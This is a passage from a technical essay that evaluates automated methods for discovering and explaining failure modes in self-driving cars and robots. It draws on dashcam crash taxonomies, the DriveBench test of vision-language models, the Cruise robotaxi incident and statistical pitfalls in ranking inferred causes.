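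The groups still seem useful for choosing demonstrations. When Khanal and colleagues removed the grouping and always requested a correction for the failure with the highest loss, success fell by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Removing the VLM's descriptions lowered success by only 1.3 points. The exact difference between the two effects is uncertain because both figures come from the same three settings, and the first change also removed the system's memory of earlier corrections.

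### Measured groups and written ones

The methods differ most in what they need besides the failures themselves:

| Method | What it groups | What it needs | Where names come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Image embeddings, predictions and labels | Correct labels | Matching text embeddings |
| PlaneSpot | Compressed embeddings and confidence | Correct labels | People |
| VISLIX | Mistakes with their surroundings | Correct boxes | VLM and language model |
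| Weakness detector | Images with the same listed features | Correct answers and a list of features | The list |
| Work-zone study | Arrangements of objects | Reference paths and a trained detector | People |
| Zetta | Departures from successful runs | Successful runs, milestones and robot states | AI agent |
| DISEIL | Geometry where the policy becomes unreliable | Exact positions, policy loss and a list of causes | Language model |
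| Language-based grouping | Written explanations | A VLM's explanation of each failure | Language model |

Groups based on robot states are tied more firmly to what happened. If the gripper was 5 cm from the bottle when it should have been holding it, that measurement stays the same however the failure is later explained. But someone has to choose what to measure, and failures that differ only in something unmeasured can't be separated. DISEIL would group a failure caused by glare with one caused by a badly trained policy if the arms and objects were in the same positions.

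Language-based groups have readable names and can reflect conditions that nobody thought to measure. However, the explainer's mistakes affect both which failures each group contains and what the group is called. With DISEIL, a wrong explanation may give a group a bad name, but the group still contains failures with similar geometry.

Zetta and DISEIL also rely on simulators, which supply exact positions and can repeat a task dozens of times. A physical robot has to estimate where objects are, and Khanal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their grouping would work with errors in those estimates. Driving is harder still, since two cars rarely face the same situation and there may be no successful run to compare with. Measurements such as speed, the gap ahead and the time between detection and braking would be easier to compare across drives.

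A company with both telemetry and video could first group its failures by telemetry, then have a vision-language model (VLM) explain several failures from each group separately. If the explanations within a group conflict, engineers should look at those clips before naming the group.

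## What patterns the methods have found

Most of the failure modes these methods have discovered match categories that experts had already written down. This is true of all three kinds of machine Gupta and colleagues studied: cars with dashcams, a robot that drives around offices, and robot arms in kitchens.

### Driving

The June 2025 version sorts the Nexar dashcam clips into nine modes. The shares are the language model's own estimates:

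| Share | Mode | What its description covers |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Rear-end collisions: insufficient following distance | The car ahead brakes or stops, and the recording car hits it |
| 25% | Right-of-way violations at intersections | A vehicle runs a red light or stop sign, or turns without yielding |
| 18% | Unsafe cut-ins and lane changes | Another vehicle moves into the recording car's lane without leaving room |
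| 8% | Lane departure and side clearance | The recording car drifts out of its lane or scrapes a parked vehicle |
| 7% | Impaired visibility | Glare, darkness, rain or an obstruction hides a hazard |
| 4% | Pedestrian and cyclist detection | The car fails to notice or yield to someone on foot or on a bicycle |
| 1% | Static obstacles and sudden intrusions | A parked car's door opens, or a vehicle pulls out of a driveway |
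| 1% | Infrastructure and clearance | A car hits a pillar, or a vehicle is too tall for an underpass |
| 1% | Other rare cases | Wrong-way driving, a tilted camera, a forklift |

Gupta and colleagues probably analysed about 700 of the Nexar clips. These must have included near-collisions, because BERTopic grouped 530 explanations of the same data and the collection has only 400 collisions. At least 130 of the clips therefore don't show a crash, although the researchers told the VLM in the prompt that every clip did.

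People were driving these cars, so some of the failure modes would probably apply to self-driving software more than others. A robotaxi will still meet drivers who cut in or run red lights. But its software sets the gap to the car ahead, so if one robotaxi followed too closely, the whole fleet probably would too, and one software change might fix it.

The filter that Moura and colleagues applied should have ruled out the pedestrian mode. The grouping step probably didn't create it, because BERTopic also found a group of 19 explanations with the keywords "pedestrian", "yield" and "crosswalk". The recording car may have hit the car ahead after that car stopped for someone at a crosswalk. A pedestrian would then have been involved in the events leading to the crash, but an engineer who worked on pedestrian detection would be fixing the wrong problem.

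### Comparison with official crash statistics

Gupta and colleagues say their driving modes closely match a list of crash scenarios from the US Department of Transportation. That list comes from *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007), which sorted an estimated 5.9 million police-reported crashes from 2004 into 37 scenarios. Each scenario, such as "lead vehicle stopped", describes how the vehicles were moving and what made the crash imminent.

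The fairest comparison is with crashes between two vehicles, because Nexar kept only events that involved other cars or trucks. Adding up the scenarios that best fit the three largest modes gives these shares:

| Type of event | Nexar modes | US two-vehicle crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 35% | 37% |
| Conflicts at junctions | 25% | 35% |
| Changing lanes or drifting | 18% | 10% |

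The same three types of crash are prominent in both, which is decent evidence that the method can find common ones. The close match for rear-end collisions is probably partly luck, because the national figures count every rear-end collision, whereas Nexar left out those in which another car hit the recording car from behind. The Nexar clips also include near-collisions, which don't appear in police records.

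Some common crash scenarios have no matching Nexar mode. Drivers losing control accounted for 10.6% of all the crashes that Najm and colleagues studied, and collisions with animals for 5.5%. These modes are missing mostly because Nexar's filter excluded animals and single-vehicle crashes, so no method could have found patterns in those crashes. In the larger of the two loss-of-control scenarios, 89% of the crashes involved only one vehicle.

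The visibility mode has the opposite problem, because none of the 37 scenarios corresponds to it. Najm and colleagues treat light, weather and obstructed views as circumstances that can accompany any scenario. They would classify a rear-end collision in heavy rain as a rear-end collision and record the rain separately. This avoids the overlap that Gupta and colleagues found when they let a crash belong to several modes.

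### Indoor navigation

The office robot's 228 collisions also produced nine modes, this time with a range for most shares:

| Share | Mode | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 40–45% | Thin, protruding objects | Chair legs, table legs |
| 20–25% | Featureless surfaces | Blank walls, white cabinets |
| 15–20% | Narrow gaps | Tight passages, misjudged turns |
| 9–12% | Low clutter | Backpacks, cables |
| 8–10% | Box-like equipment | Computer towers, carts |
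| 8–10% | Structural edges | Door frames, wall corners |
| 5–7% | Bins | Trash and recycling bins |
| 3–5% | Transparent and reflective surfaces | Glass doors, mirrors |
| Under 2% | Overhead fixtures | Low ceilings, pipes |

Even the lower ends of these ranges add up to 108%, so some collisions must belong to more than one mode or some estimates must be too high. The appendix supports the first explanation, since the estimates for narrow gaps and low clutter matched the counts only when a collision could belong to several modes. For example, a collision with a backpack in a tight passage belongs to both.

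If no collision had more than two modes, a total of 108% would mean that about 18 of the 228 collisions had two. The upper ends of the ranges add up to 136%, which would mean that about 82 did. Rough estimation probably also affects these totals, and the ranges may reflect different estimates in the merged candidate taxonomies.

The overlap matters when engineers estimate what a repair would achieve. Najm and colleagues give the example of two safety measures that are each 10% effective. Together they are about 20% effective if they prevent different crashes, but 10% if they prevent the same ones. In the office, better detection of backpacks and wider clearance in passages might prevent many of the same collisions.

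The smallest mode is doubtful. According to its description, the robot drives into low-hanging fixtures because its sensors have a blind spot above them. But a ground robot in an office is unlikely to hit a ceiling, and the appendix has example images for seven of the nine modes but none for this one. The mode accounts for under 2% of the 228 collisions, which is at most four, so a few wrong explanations could have created it.

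### Robot arms

For robot arms, the best evidence is that the taxonomy for RoboFail's kitchen videos covered all eight of the experts' failure modes. Some of these failures arise in planning, when the robot skips a step, does the steps in the wrong order or switches on the wrong burner. Others arise in control, when the plan is right but the gripper loses the object on the way. Others arise in perception, when the robot misidentifies the object or misjudges its position, for instance because its camera has shifted.

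RoboFail's developers chose which failures to stage, so how often each failure mode appears in the dataset is weak evidence of whether robots have more trouble with planning, control or perception.

### Four kinds of pattern and the evidence they need

The findings from all three settings include conditions around the machine, properties of objects, interactions with others, and errors inside the system:

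| Kind of pattern | Examples | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| External condition | Glare, rain, darkness | How often the machine works safely in the same condition |
| Object property | Glass doors, thin chair legs | How often it handles such objects correctly, and what its perception system detected |
| Interaction | Cut-ins, failures to yield | The movements of everyone involved, and the time available to react |
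| Internal error | Skipped plan step, late brake command | The plan, commands and internal states |

Comparing crashes with safe driving helps show which external conditions are riskier. In the national crash data, darkness was more common than bad weather, but the crash rate appears to rise more in bad weather. About 27% of the crashes happened in the dark and 16% in bad weather. Najm and colleagues cite a field test in which 66 drivers covered about 25% of their distance in the dark and 10% in bad weather. Taken at face value, these numbers imply a crash rate per mile about 1.1 times as high in the dark as in the light, and 1.7 times as high in bad weather as in clear weather. Najm and colleagues caution that this is only a simple comparison of percentages, and the 66 test drivers may not drive when and where other Americans do.

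Object properties need a similar comparison. Gannamaneni and colleagues provide one by calculating an error rate for each feature, which takes into account the examples that the model got right. They point out that collecting every mistake would trivially produce a group with a high error rate, but that group would not show what the mistakes have in common.

They also want each weakness to correspond to something a person can recognise, so that developers know what data to collect. "Thin chair legs" meets this requirement. But the 228 office recordings all show collisions, so we can't tell from them how often the robot drove past a chair safely.

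In interactions, the fix depends on who made the mistake. If the recording car ran a red light, a self-driving car in its place would need to obey the signal, but if the other car ran it, the self-driving car would need to anticipate the danger and brake, which is often harder. The right-of-way mode, described only as "a vehicle" failing to yield, combines both cases in its 25% share.

The time available to react also limits what a repair can do. Moura and colleagues had annotators mark the earliest moment at which a driver should have intervened. This was 1.6 seconds before the event on average, and only a few frames before it in some clips. A car at 50 km/h travels about 22 metres in 1.6 seconds, so some of the cut-ins may have been unavoidable by the time any driver or software could see them.

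Internal errors are the hardest to establish from video, and even police reports often lack the necessary information. In the data Najm and colleagues used, it was unknown for 42% of drivers whether they had been distracted. A self-driving car can record far more about its own decisions than a police officer can learn about a driver's, but Gupta and colleagues' driving analysis used only dashcam images.

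### Events and repairable causes

An engineer can't fix the cause of a rear-end collision without knowing why the car failed to stop, which can happen for many reasons. General Motors developed an older list of 44 crash types, partly from police reports. By a count of the descriptions that Najm and colleagues reprint, eleven of the 44 types end with one vehicle hitting another from behind. In one, the driver follows too closely. In others, the driver reaches for something on the floor, misses the brake pedal, has faulty brakes or can't see through blowing snow.

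A camera pointed at the road would record much the same footage whether the cause was a dropped item, a missed pedal or faulty brakes. Gupta and colleagues' largest failure mode nevertheless has "Insufficient Following Distance" in its name. Its longer description is more careful and also includes drivers who don't react in time.

BERTopic's results suggest that the VLM's explanations varied too. Four of its groups, with 194 explanations in total, have keywords about rear-end collisions or following distance. The keywords include "safe" and "distance" in two of these groups, which have 71 explanations in total, and "react" in another, which has 40. Rear-end collisions make up about 37% of the explanations that BERTopic grouped, which is similar to Gupta and colleagues' estimate, but it isn't clear that they all have the same cause.

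Conversely, one cause can lead to several kinds of event. Najm and colleagues give the example of a driver who loses control by going too fast. The car might leave the road, hit the vehicle ahead or sideswipe one in the next lane, but a system that detects excessive speed could help in all three cases. They therefore put loss of control ahead of most other scenarios when sorting crashes. A taxonomy based only on the type of collision would split these crashes into three modes, and each might look too small to be worth fixing.

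### Rediscovery and novelty

Gupta and colleagues treat matches with known categories as evidence that their method works. For the office robot, they note that earlier research had already identified walls and chairs as problems through manual inspection and reachability analysis, which calculates the starting positions from which a robot will eventually collide. The driving modes resemble the 2007 crash scenarios, and the kitchen modes match the experts' list.

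These matches support the method's validity, since a method that missed rear-end collisions or blank walls would be hard to trust. But they don't show that it can find a failure mode nobody knew about. The match in driving is also weaker evidence than it seems, because language models learn from public text that includes descriptions of common crashes. A model might produce much the same list without any clips. This would be easy to check by asking it for such a list, and only the differences between the two lists would then count as something it had learned from the data.

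The more surprising modes have less support. With about 700 driving clips, a mode with a 1% share contains about seven. The VLM's explanations are wrong often enough that all seven could well be similar mistakes, so people would need to watch those clips before treating the mode as a discovery. VISLIX provides a better example of an unexpected finding. It found a detector mistaking barrels in a motorcycle's sidecar for a car, and the correct labels confirm that the detector was wrong.

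A stronger test of novelty would be to plant an unusual fault and see whether the method finds it. For instance, engineers could make a simulated robot turn too late whenever it passes a green door, mix the resulting collisions with several hundred ordinary ones, and run the analysis without mentioning the fault. Domino's developers ran a similar test on image classifiers. Gupta and colleagues report no such test for robots or cars, so it is unknown how often their method would find the green-door fault, or whether it would group those collisions with other door-frame collisions under "Structural Edges".

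## How an inferred cause can mislead engineers

Engineers respond to a failure mode by changing software, collecting training data or adding a check to the vehicle. If the inferred cause is wrong, they may spend months on a repair that prevents few failures, while the real fault stays in the fleet. This can happen even if every explanation in the group fits its clip and the group has a sensible name.

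### Causes that the video doesn't show

Suppose a self-driving car runs into a van on a wet road because a software fault delays its brake commands by half a second. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 7 metres in that time. The video shows the wet road and the shrinking gap to the van but not the delay, so a VLM would probably give the road or the gap as the cause.

Engineers might then make the car follow half a second further behind. The longer gap makes up for the braking delay, so rear-end collisions fall and the explanation seems right. But the car still brakes late, and a longer gap to the vehicle ahead doesn't help when a child runs into the road.

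Hidden causes like this are common enough that Seegers and colleagues designed their diagnosis system for autonomous trucks around them. A problem engineers notice in the driving software may come from a sensor, a delay between two modules, a wrong configuration value or an outside service. A robotaxi can also receive a wrong instruction from a remote operator, which a camera facing the road won't record.

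A clip can also start too late to include the cause. People often write their reports after a truck has stopped, so the time they note can be several minutes after the fault began. A short clip cut around that time would show only the consequences.

The best remedy is to give the explainer the timing of detections, commands and movements, and to allow it to output that the evidence doesn't show a cause. In the example, an engineer could compare the time of each brake command with when the car began to slow down. The delay would probably be easier to find because it would appear in uneventful drives too.

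### Answers without images

A VLM may give a driving answer that sounds right without using the images much. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with a benchmark called DriveBench. They asked 12 models about other road users, what would happen next and what the car should do. They gave the models clean images, images degraded in 15 ways (such as by rain, blur or lost frames), and completely black images. An older language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored the answers out of 100.

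The results for three of the models show how much they differed:

| Model | Task | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Planning | 75.8 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o | Prediction | 51.3 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | Planning | 61.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | Prediction | 49.4 | 5.6 |
| DriveLM | Planning | 68.7 | 65.2 |
| DriveLM | Prediction | 44.3 | 4.7 |

GPT-4o did almost as well without visual input as with it. Without it, the other two models did much worse on prediction but only slightly worse on planning, perhaps because "slow down and keep your distance" is reasonable advice in most traffic.

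The scoring may explain part of this, since it also rewarded clear and coherent writing. But multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving gave similar results. GPT-4o chose the right answer 59.0% of the time with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, below the 33% expected from guessing. People scored 93.3% with clean images.

The questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the image, and a model can use those clues to predict how a car is likely to be moving. Similarly, mentioning a collision in a crash prompt is enough to suggest a few common causes.

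Xie and colleagues also tried mentioning the damage in the question, for instance by referring to a snowy day or a camera crash. Accuracy then fell for most models, and some responded that they couldn't tell. The test scores such a response lower than a lucky guess, but it would be much more useful to engineers trying to explain a crash. The result suggests that some models can detect poor evidence, but only when the prompt raises the possibility.

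These models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the questions were about why a crash had happened, so newer explainers may rely on the images much more. A company could easily test its own explainer by replacing the frames of 100 clips with black ones, keeping the prompt the same, and counting how often the model gives each cause. If it still gives a short following distance as the cause in a third of its answers, the prompt and the model's general knowledge could be producing much of that failure mode. Replacing each clip with one of a different crash would be a harder test, because the model couldn't notice that the images were missing.

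This check matters more for following distance than for most causes, because Xie and colleagues list "maintain a safe distance" among the stock phrases that models default to. Gupta and colleagues' largest driving mode may well be real, but a model might also have produced it without any evidence.

### When the vehicle's own record is wrong

Telemetry can reveal causes that the video doesn't show. But along with measurements such as wheel speed, logs contain the software's own classifications, such as "side impact", which can be wrong.

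A Cruise robotaxi made such a mistake in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. Almost at once it began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA, identifies the collision detection software as the cause. That software determined whether the car pulled over or stayed still, based partly on where the car had been hit. It classified this crash as a side impact and made the car pull over. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent, an outside engineering firm, also found that the car had misclassified the crash.

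*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from the published investigation. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, so its left front wheel began to spin. The software detected the wheel slip and stopped the car without recognising that somebody was underneath. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

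The telemetry would show a side impact, an attempt to pull over, wheel slip and a stop. A language model given only this log might plausibly infer a slippery road or a fault in the traction control. Engineers who then made the car better at driving through wheel slip could have made a similar crash worse, because the slip stopped the car. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian up to 30 metres.

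An explainer should have both the video and the telemetry, because the video is used to correct the telemetry in this case, and the reverse is true in the example of the late brake command. Each telemetry entry should be labeled as a measurement or a classification. When a classification matters to the diagnosis, engineers should check it against the images and the raw sensor data.

Besides the misclassification, the car's behaviour before the collision was worth fixing. Cruise's software update would have kept the car still after the collision. But Koopman points out that the car had earlier accelerated towards the woman while she was crossing its lane, and that it could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she re-entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact.

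Short summaries tend to omit such details. Axios reports Exponent's finding that the robotaxi accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian, which fits the period before the other car hit her. But in Koopman's timeline, which uses Exponent's report, the robotaxi stopped tracking her two seconds before it hit her and then recognised her only intermittently. A one-sentence cause for this crash would probably omit the lost tracking, which matters to anyone working on the tracking software.

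### Errors that pile up in one group

Wrong explanations do the most damage to a ranking of failure modes when they keep naming the same cause. Suppose that 100 crashes have two causes. In 60 of them the car followed too closely, which is visible in the video (cause A). In the other 40 a brake command arrived late, which isn't (cause B). The explainer reports A for 90% of the first kind and 70% of the second, and B for the rest:

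| True cause | Crashes | Reported as A | Reported as B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, followed too closely | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| B, late brake command | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 18 |

Cause A appears to account for 82 crashes, but cause B produced 28 of them. The reported counts make A look more than four times as common as B, when it is only one and a half times as common.

This can change which repair the team makes first. Suppose that repairing A takes three months, repairing B takes one, and each repair prevents every crash with that cause. According to the reports, a month of work on A prevents about 27 crashes and a month on B prevents 18, so the team would start with A. The true figures are 20 for A and 40 for B, so the team should start with B.

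The explainer in this example is right about 66 of the 100 crashes. If it were equally accurate for both causes and its mistakes were spread over many different causes, it would report about 40 crashes for A and 26 for B. Both totals would be too low, but their ratio would be about right, so the team would still choose the right repair. Engineers therefore can't tell from accuracy alone how far to trust a ranking.

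Collecting more data doesn't help, because 10,000 crashes would produce about 8,200 reports of A. Running the same model several times probably wouldn't help much either, since it could make the same mistake each time.

In an extreme example of a repeated answer from DriveBench, the model LLaVA-1.5 answered that the vehicle in question was "going ahead" under every kind of image damage. Such repetition can be hard to notice. In the dataset from which Xie and colleagues built DriveBench, about 79% of the correct answers about the car's own movement were "going straight", so a model that always gave that answer would have looked fairly accurate. They rebalanced the answers for this reason.

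If a team knows how often the explainer confuses the two causes, it can correct the totals. Let $q$ be the share of crashes reported as A, $a$ the share of true A crashes reported as A, and $b$ the share of true B crashes reported as A. The true share of A is then

$$p = \frac{q - b}{a - b} = \frac{0.82 - 0.70}{0.90 - 0.70} = 0.60$$

The correction is sensitive to small errors in $a$ and $b$ when they are close together. If the team estimated $b$ as 0.75 instead of 0.70, it would get 0.47 and conclude that B was the more common cause. The team would need to check many crashes by hand to estimate these rates well enough.

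A smaller check can at least reveal the problem. If engineers examined the telemetry from ten crashes chosen at random from the 82 in group A, they would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one that belonged in B. If they watched only the video, they might well agree with the VLM.

### Looking only at failures

A circumstance can appear in many failures simply because it is common. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs, 100 of them fail, and 40 of the failures involve thin objects such as chair legs. Whether thin objects are a special problem depends on how many of all the runs contained them:

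| Runs with thin objects | Failure rate with them | Failure rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 6.7% |
| 400 | 10% | 10% |
| 800 | 5% | 30% |

The same 100 failures appear in every row. In the first row, the robot fails six times as often when thin objects are present. In the second, thin objects make no difference to the failure rate, and in the third, the robot fails less often when they are present.

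Thin objects are also the largest failure mode for Gupta and colleagues' office robot. Without data from the robot's successful runs, we can't tell which of the three rows describes this mode.

A high share of failures can still justify a repair. If the robot hit a chair leg in 40 runs, better detection of chair legs might prevent those collisions, even if the robot was no worse at avoiding chairs than other obstacles. Relying on the share is a more serious mistake for background conditions such as low sun. If the sun is low just as often in ordinary driving as in failures, extra training data from sunny evenings may not reduce failures.

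A higher failure rate doesn't establish a cause either. Take the first row of the table, and suppose that some of the runs were in crowded rooms:

| Room | Failures with thin objects | Failures without thin objects |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 39 of 75 (52%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Open | 1 of 25 (4%) | 34 of 850 (4%) |

The totals are the same as before, with 40 failures in 100 runs and 60 in 900. But within each kind of room, thin objects make no difference to the failure rate. They seemed dangerous because most of the runs with them were in crowded rooms. An engineer who collected images of chair legs would be working on the wrong problem, and wider clearance in crowded rooms would probably help more.

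To avoid this, a team needs a small sample of successful runs. Thin objects would appear in 40% of the successes if they were in 400 of the 1,000 runs, but in only about 7% if they were in 100. Checking 100 random successes would easily tell these cases apart.

A language model can do much of the checking. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes SemSlicer, a tool that turns a suspected problem into a yes-or-no question and applies it to every item in a dataset. In one example, a program that detects abusive comments may wrongly flag harmless ones about Muslims. Searching for "Muslim" and "Islam" would miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey, but a language model can recognise that they are related.

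SemSlicer works on text, but for a robot, a VLM could answer a question such as "Does the robot pass within a metre of a chair leg?" for both failed and successful runs. The prompt shouldn't reveal which runs failed, because a model told about a collision may be more likely to report a possible cause. The clips should also stop before the failure, or the outcome will be obvious.

Nexar's clips of normal driving could serve as a comparison group for the dashcam crashes. If glare were as common in those clips as in the crashes, the case for a visibility problem would be weaker. The comparison would be imperfect because hard braking or sudden acceleration also triggered those recordings. A random sample of all driving would be better, and a company with its own fleet should be able to get one.

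### Convincing groups with wrong descriptions

A description that fits most of the failures in a group may not identify a real weakness. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this on groups produced by Domino and PlaneSpot, two algorithms that group an image model's mistakes by their embeddings.

The researchers trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and used five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20 groups of photographs on which the model did badly. For comparison, they made 20 more groups by picking missed objects at random.

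The participants were 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 20 photographs from each of 12 groups, with marks on the ones where the model had missed the object. They also saw the model's overall accuracy. For each group, they described the kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly. Three people described each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

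Johnson and colleagues then tested the descriptions on a wider set of photographs. They counted a description as correct if

$$\text{accuracy on all photographs of the object} - \text{accuracy on those that match} > 0.20$$

The description "trains in the snow" would be correct if, for example, the model found 70% of all trains but only 33% of trains in the snow. The researchers used CLIP to search for photographs that might match each description, then confirmed up to 40 matches by hand. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the 180 descriptions and left out the other 44.

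| Source of the groups | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fit, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |

Both algorithms did better than random mistakes, but only Domino's lead was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's lead of 14 percentage points could be due to chance, because there were only roughly 40 to 50 usable descriptions from each source. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions were wrong.

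The number of photographs that fitted a description indicated almost nothing about whether the description was correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the descriptions for the two algorithms. The averages in the table are consistent with this, since Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups were equally easy to summarise but their descriptions were correct at very different rates.

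Johnson and colleagues suggest that an inferred cause can mislead engineers because the algorithms look for mistakes. Suppose a detector misses 10% of stop signs in the snow and 10% of all others. If there are 300 snowy signs, it misses 30, and an algorithm could put 20 of those in one group. Everyone who saw the group would describe it as "stop signs in the snow". The description would fit every photograph, even though the detector misses signs just as often without snow. A company that then spent the winter collecting snowy images would gain little, and Johnson and colleagues warn that this could make the model worse elsewhere.

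People also interpreted the same photographs differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from the algorithms. For one group, everyone wrote that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. All three disagreed on 30% of the groups.

The students in the study described where a model did badly on everyday photographs. They didn't work with robot logs or explain why the model failed, so the same percentages may not apply to crashes. But there are two reasons to expect the problem to be at least as bad with failure logs. The students could see some of the model's successes and its overall accuracy, while a collection of crashes includes neither. Working out a cause is also usually harder than describing a photograph.

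Automatic naming can also hide disagreement, because a language model that writes one name for each failure mode doesn't show that engineers would have chosen different ones. A company could have two or three engineers describe a sample of a group's clips before they see the model's name for it. If their descriptions differ, the group probably doesn't justify a repair yet.

When engineers agree with an inferred cause, they should still collect new examples that match its description, including ones where the system did well, and compare the failure rates. Johnson and colleagues recommend looking for examples that contradict a hypothesis, because most existing tools retrieve the examples most similar to those that suggested it. To test the hypothesis "the robot hits glass doors", engineers would search for runs in which the robot stopped safely in front of one.

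### The first theory sticks

A diagnosis can also go wrong through anchoring, in which an early guess affects how a person or model interprets everything that follows. If a report begins with "probably the wet road", an investigator may check the weather and the tyres and never compare the times of the brake commands.

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) studied how language models diagnose faults in cloud software, where one faulty component can cause alarms in many others. They ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses with six openly available models, using data from two systems. The model received all the information at once in some runs and could investigate step by step in others, for example by looking up which components depended on each other. It then gave three ranked guesses about which component had failed and how.

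On the easier system, the best model included the right answer among its three guesses only 36% of the time. On the harder system, which had more components and more kinds of fault, the best result was 9%.

The team developed a list of 16 reasoning errors and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 of the runs. Two researchers reviewed 30 of those runs, with very high agreement. One error on the list is anchoring, which means settling too early on one hypothesis and neglecting the alternatives. A related error is failing to drop a claim after later evidence contradicts it.

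Both errors, along with going round in circles and choosing evidence arbitrarily, were strongly associated with wrong answers. When any of these four was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, and at least 45% lower in relative terms. For example, if models were right in 40% of the runs without anchoring, they would be right in at most 22% of the runs with it.

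Riddell and colleagues report only a correlation between anchoring and wrong answers. Difficult faults could make a model more likely both to cling to a weak theory and to be wrong. An experiment could test whether anchoring causes the errors by giving models the same fault with and without a misleading first guess. Seegers and colleagues describe the finding more strongly, as evidence that a model rarely changes course once it has a theory.

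A second group of researchers saw similar behaviour. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that had trouble revising their hypotheses and deciding when to stop investigating. Some also confused closely related faults, such as a wrong port and a wrong protocol in a health check. The study doesn't estimate how common these problems were.

Riddell and colleagues gave the models written alerts about one known fault at a time in a cloud system, while a vehicle's log contains video and continuous measurements, and several things may go wrong together. They didn't test the strongest commercial models, which may be better at revising a first diagnosis. They caution that their results may not apply to other fields. The percentages probably won't carry over to vehicles, but people and models can stick with a first theory in any kind of diagnosis.

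Giving an explainer more data does not always help. In the same study, removing the alerts about calls between components often improved the diagnoses, apparently because those alerts were numerous and distracting, but removing the measurements or the text logs made the diagnoses worse. For a vehicle, a short timeline of the relevant commands and detections may therefore work better than the whole log.

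Gupta and colleagues' explainer has less opportunity to revise its theory than the cloud agents did, because it writes a description and a cause in a single answer. Anchoring could still occur later, because once a failure mode is called "Insufficient Following Distance", that name is the first theory every engineer reads, and the assignment prompt also gives it to the language model.

The field reports that Seegers and colleagues worked with sometimes included the reporter's own idea of the cause, and in early experiments a single AI agent tended to adopt it. The team therefore removed the suspected cause from the description that most of the agents receive. One separate agent is told the suspected cause and has to look for evidence both for and against it.

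The system keeps the reporter's theory, although removing it would have been simpler, because people in the field sometimes notice things that aren't obvious in the logs. In one of the 12 test incidents, a single agent followed a misleading theory. In another, the agent that examined the reporter's theory was the only one to produce a fully correct explanation. Two incidents are too few to show how often either happens, but keeping the theory and isolating it requires only one extra agent.

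## Testing an inferred cause

Testing an inferred cause can take anywhere from an afternoon with existing recordings to several months. The table applies five tests, ordered from the quickest to the strongest, to the earlier example of a car that hit a van on a wet road because its brake commands took effect half a second late.

| Test | In the wet-road crash | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with matched successful runs | Find safe stops on the same wet road and check whether the brakes responded faster | The runs may differ in other ways |
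| Look for contradicting telemetry | Compare the time of the brake command with the time the car began to slow | The log may lack the relevant signal |
| Predict failures in new logs | Predict which cars will have trouble stopping next month | A mere correlation can also predict well |
| Change the cause and re-run | Remove the delay in a simulation of the crash | The simulator may leave out something important |
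| Repair the cause and watch | Fix the delay and count later collisions | It is slow, and other things change meanwhile |

### Tests that need only recordings

Engineers can compare failures with a random sample of successful runs to see whether a circumstance is unusually common in failures. In a matched comparison, they pair each failure with a successful run in the same place and in similar weather and traffic, then look at the pairs in which only one run had the suspected cause.

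Suppose there are 60 pairs, each with one failed run and one successful run, and that in 22 of them only one run had the braking delay. The delay was in the failed run in 18 of those pairs and in the successful run in the other 4. If the delay had nothing to do with the failures, the split should be close to 11 and 11, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The wet road can't explain the difference, because both runs in each pair were on a wet road. Worn tyres could still explain it if the cars with the delay happened to be the oldest.

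Engineers shouldn't match runs on anything that the suspected cause affects. A car that brakes late for a van reaches it at a higher speed, so pairing runs with the same final speed would hide much of the effect of the delay.

Telemetry can rule out a cause with a single observation. If the car began to slow 0.05 seconds after the brake command, a half-second braking delay didn't cause that crash. The order of events can also rule out a cause, since a sensor error that began after the car had committed to a manoeuvre can't have caused the decision to make it.

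A prediction is a useful test only if the competing explanations predict different things. Whether the cause is the brake delay or the wet road, cars with slow brakes should have trouble in the rain. The two explanations differ for cars with slow brakes on dry roads and cars with normal brakes on wet roads, so engineers should look at those two groups in the new logs. They should write down their predictions before looking, because it's easy to find a pattern that fits afterwards.

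### The Volvo study

Seegers and colleagues tested a system that checks explanations against telemetry from real incidents. It diagnoses faults in the driverless haulage trucks of Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which operates them commercially at customer sites in Europe. The system starts from a recording and a ticket, a short report that somebody files when a truck misbehaves. It then works as follows:

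1. An AI agent rewrites the ticket as a neutral description of the symptoms and stores any theory about the cause separately.
2. The system searches the logs for the last moment of normal operation and the first error.
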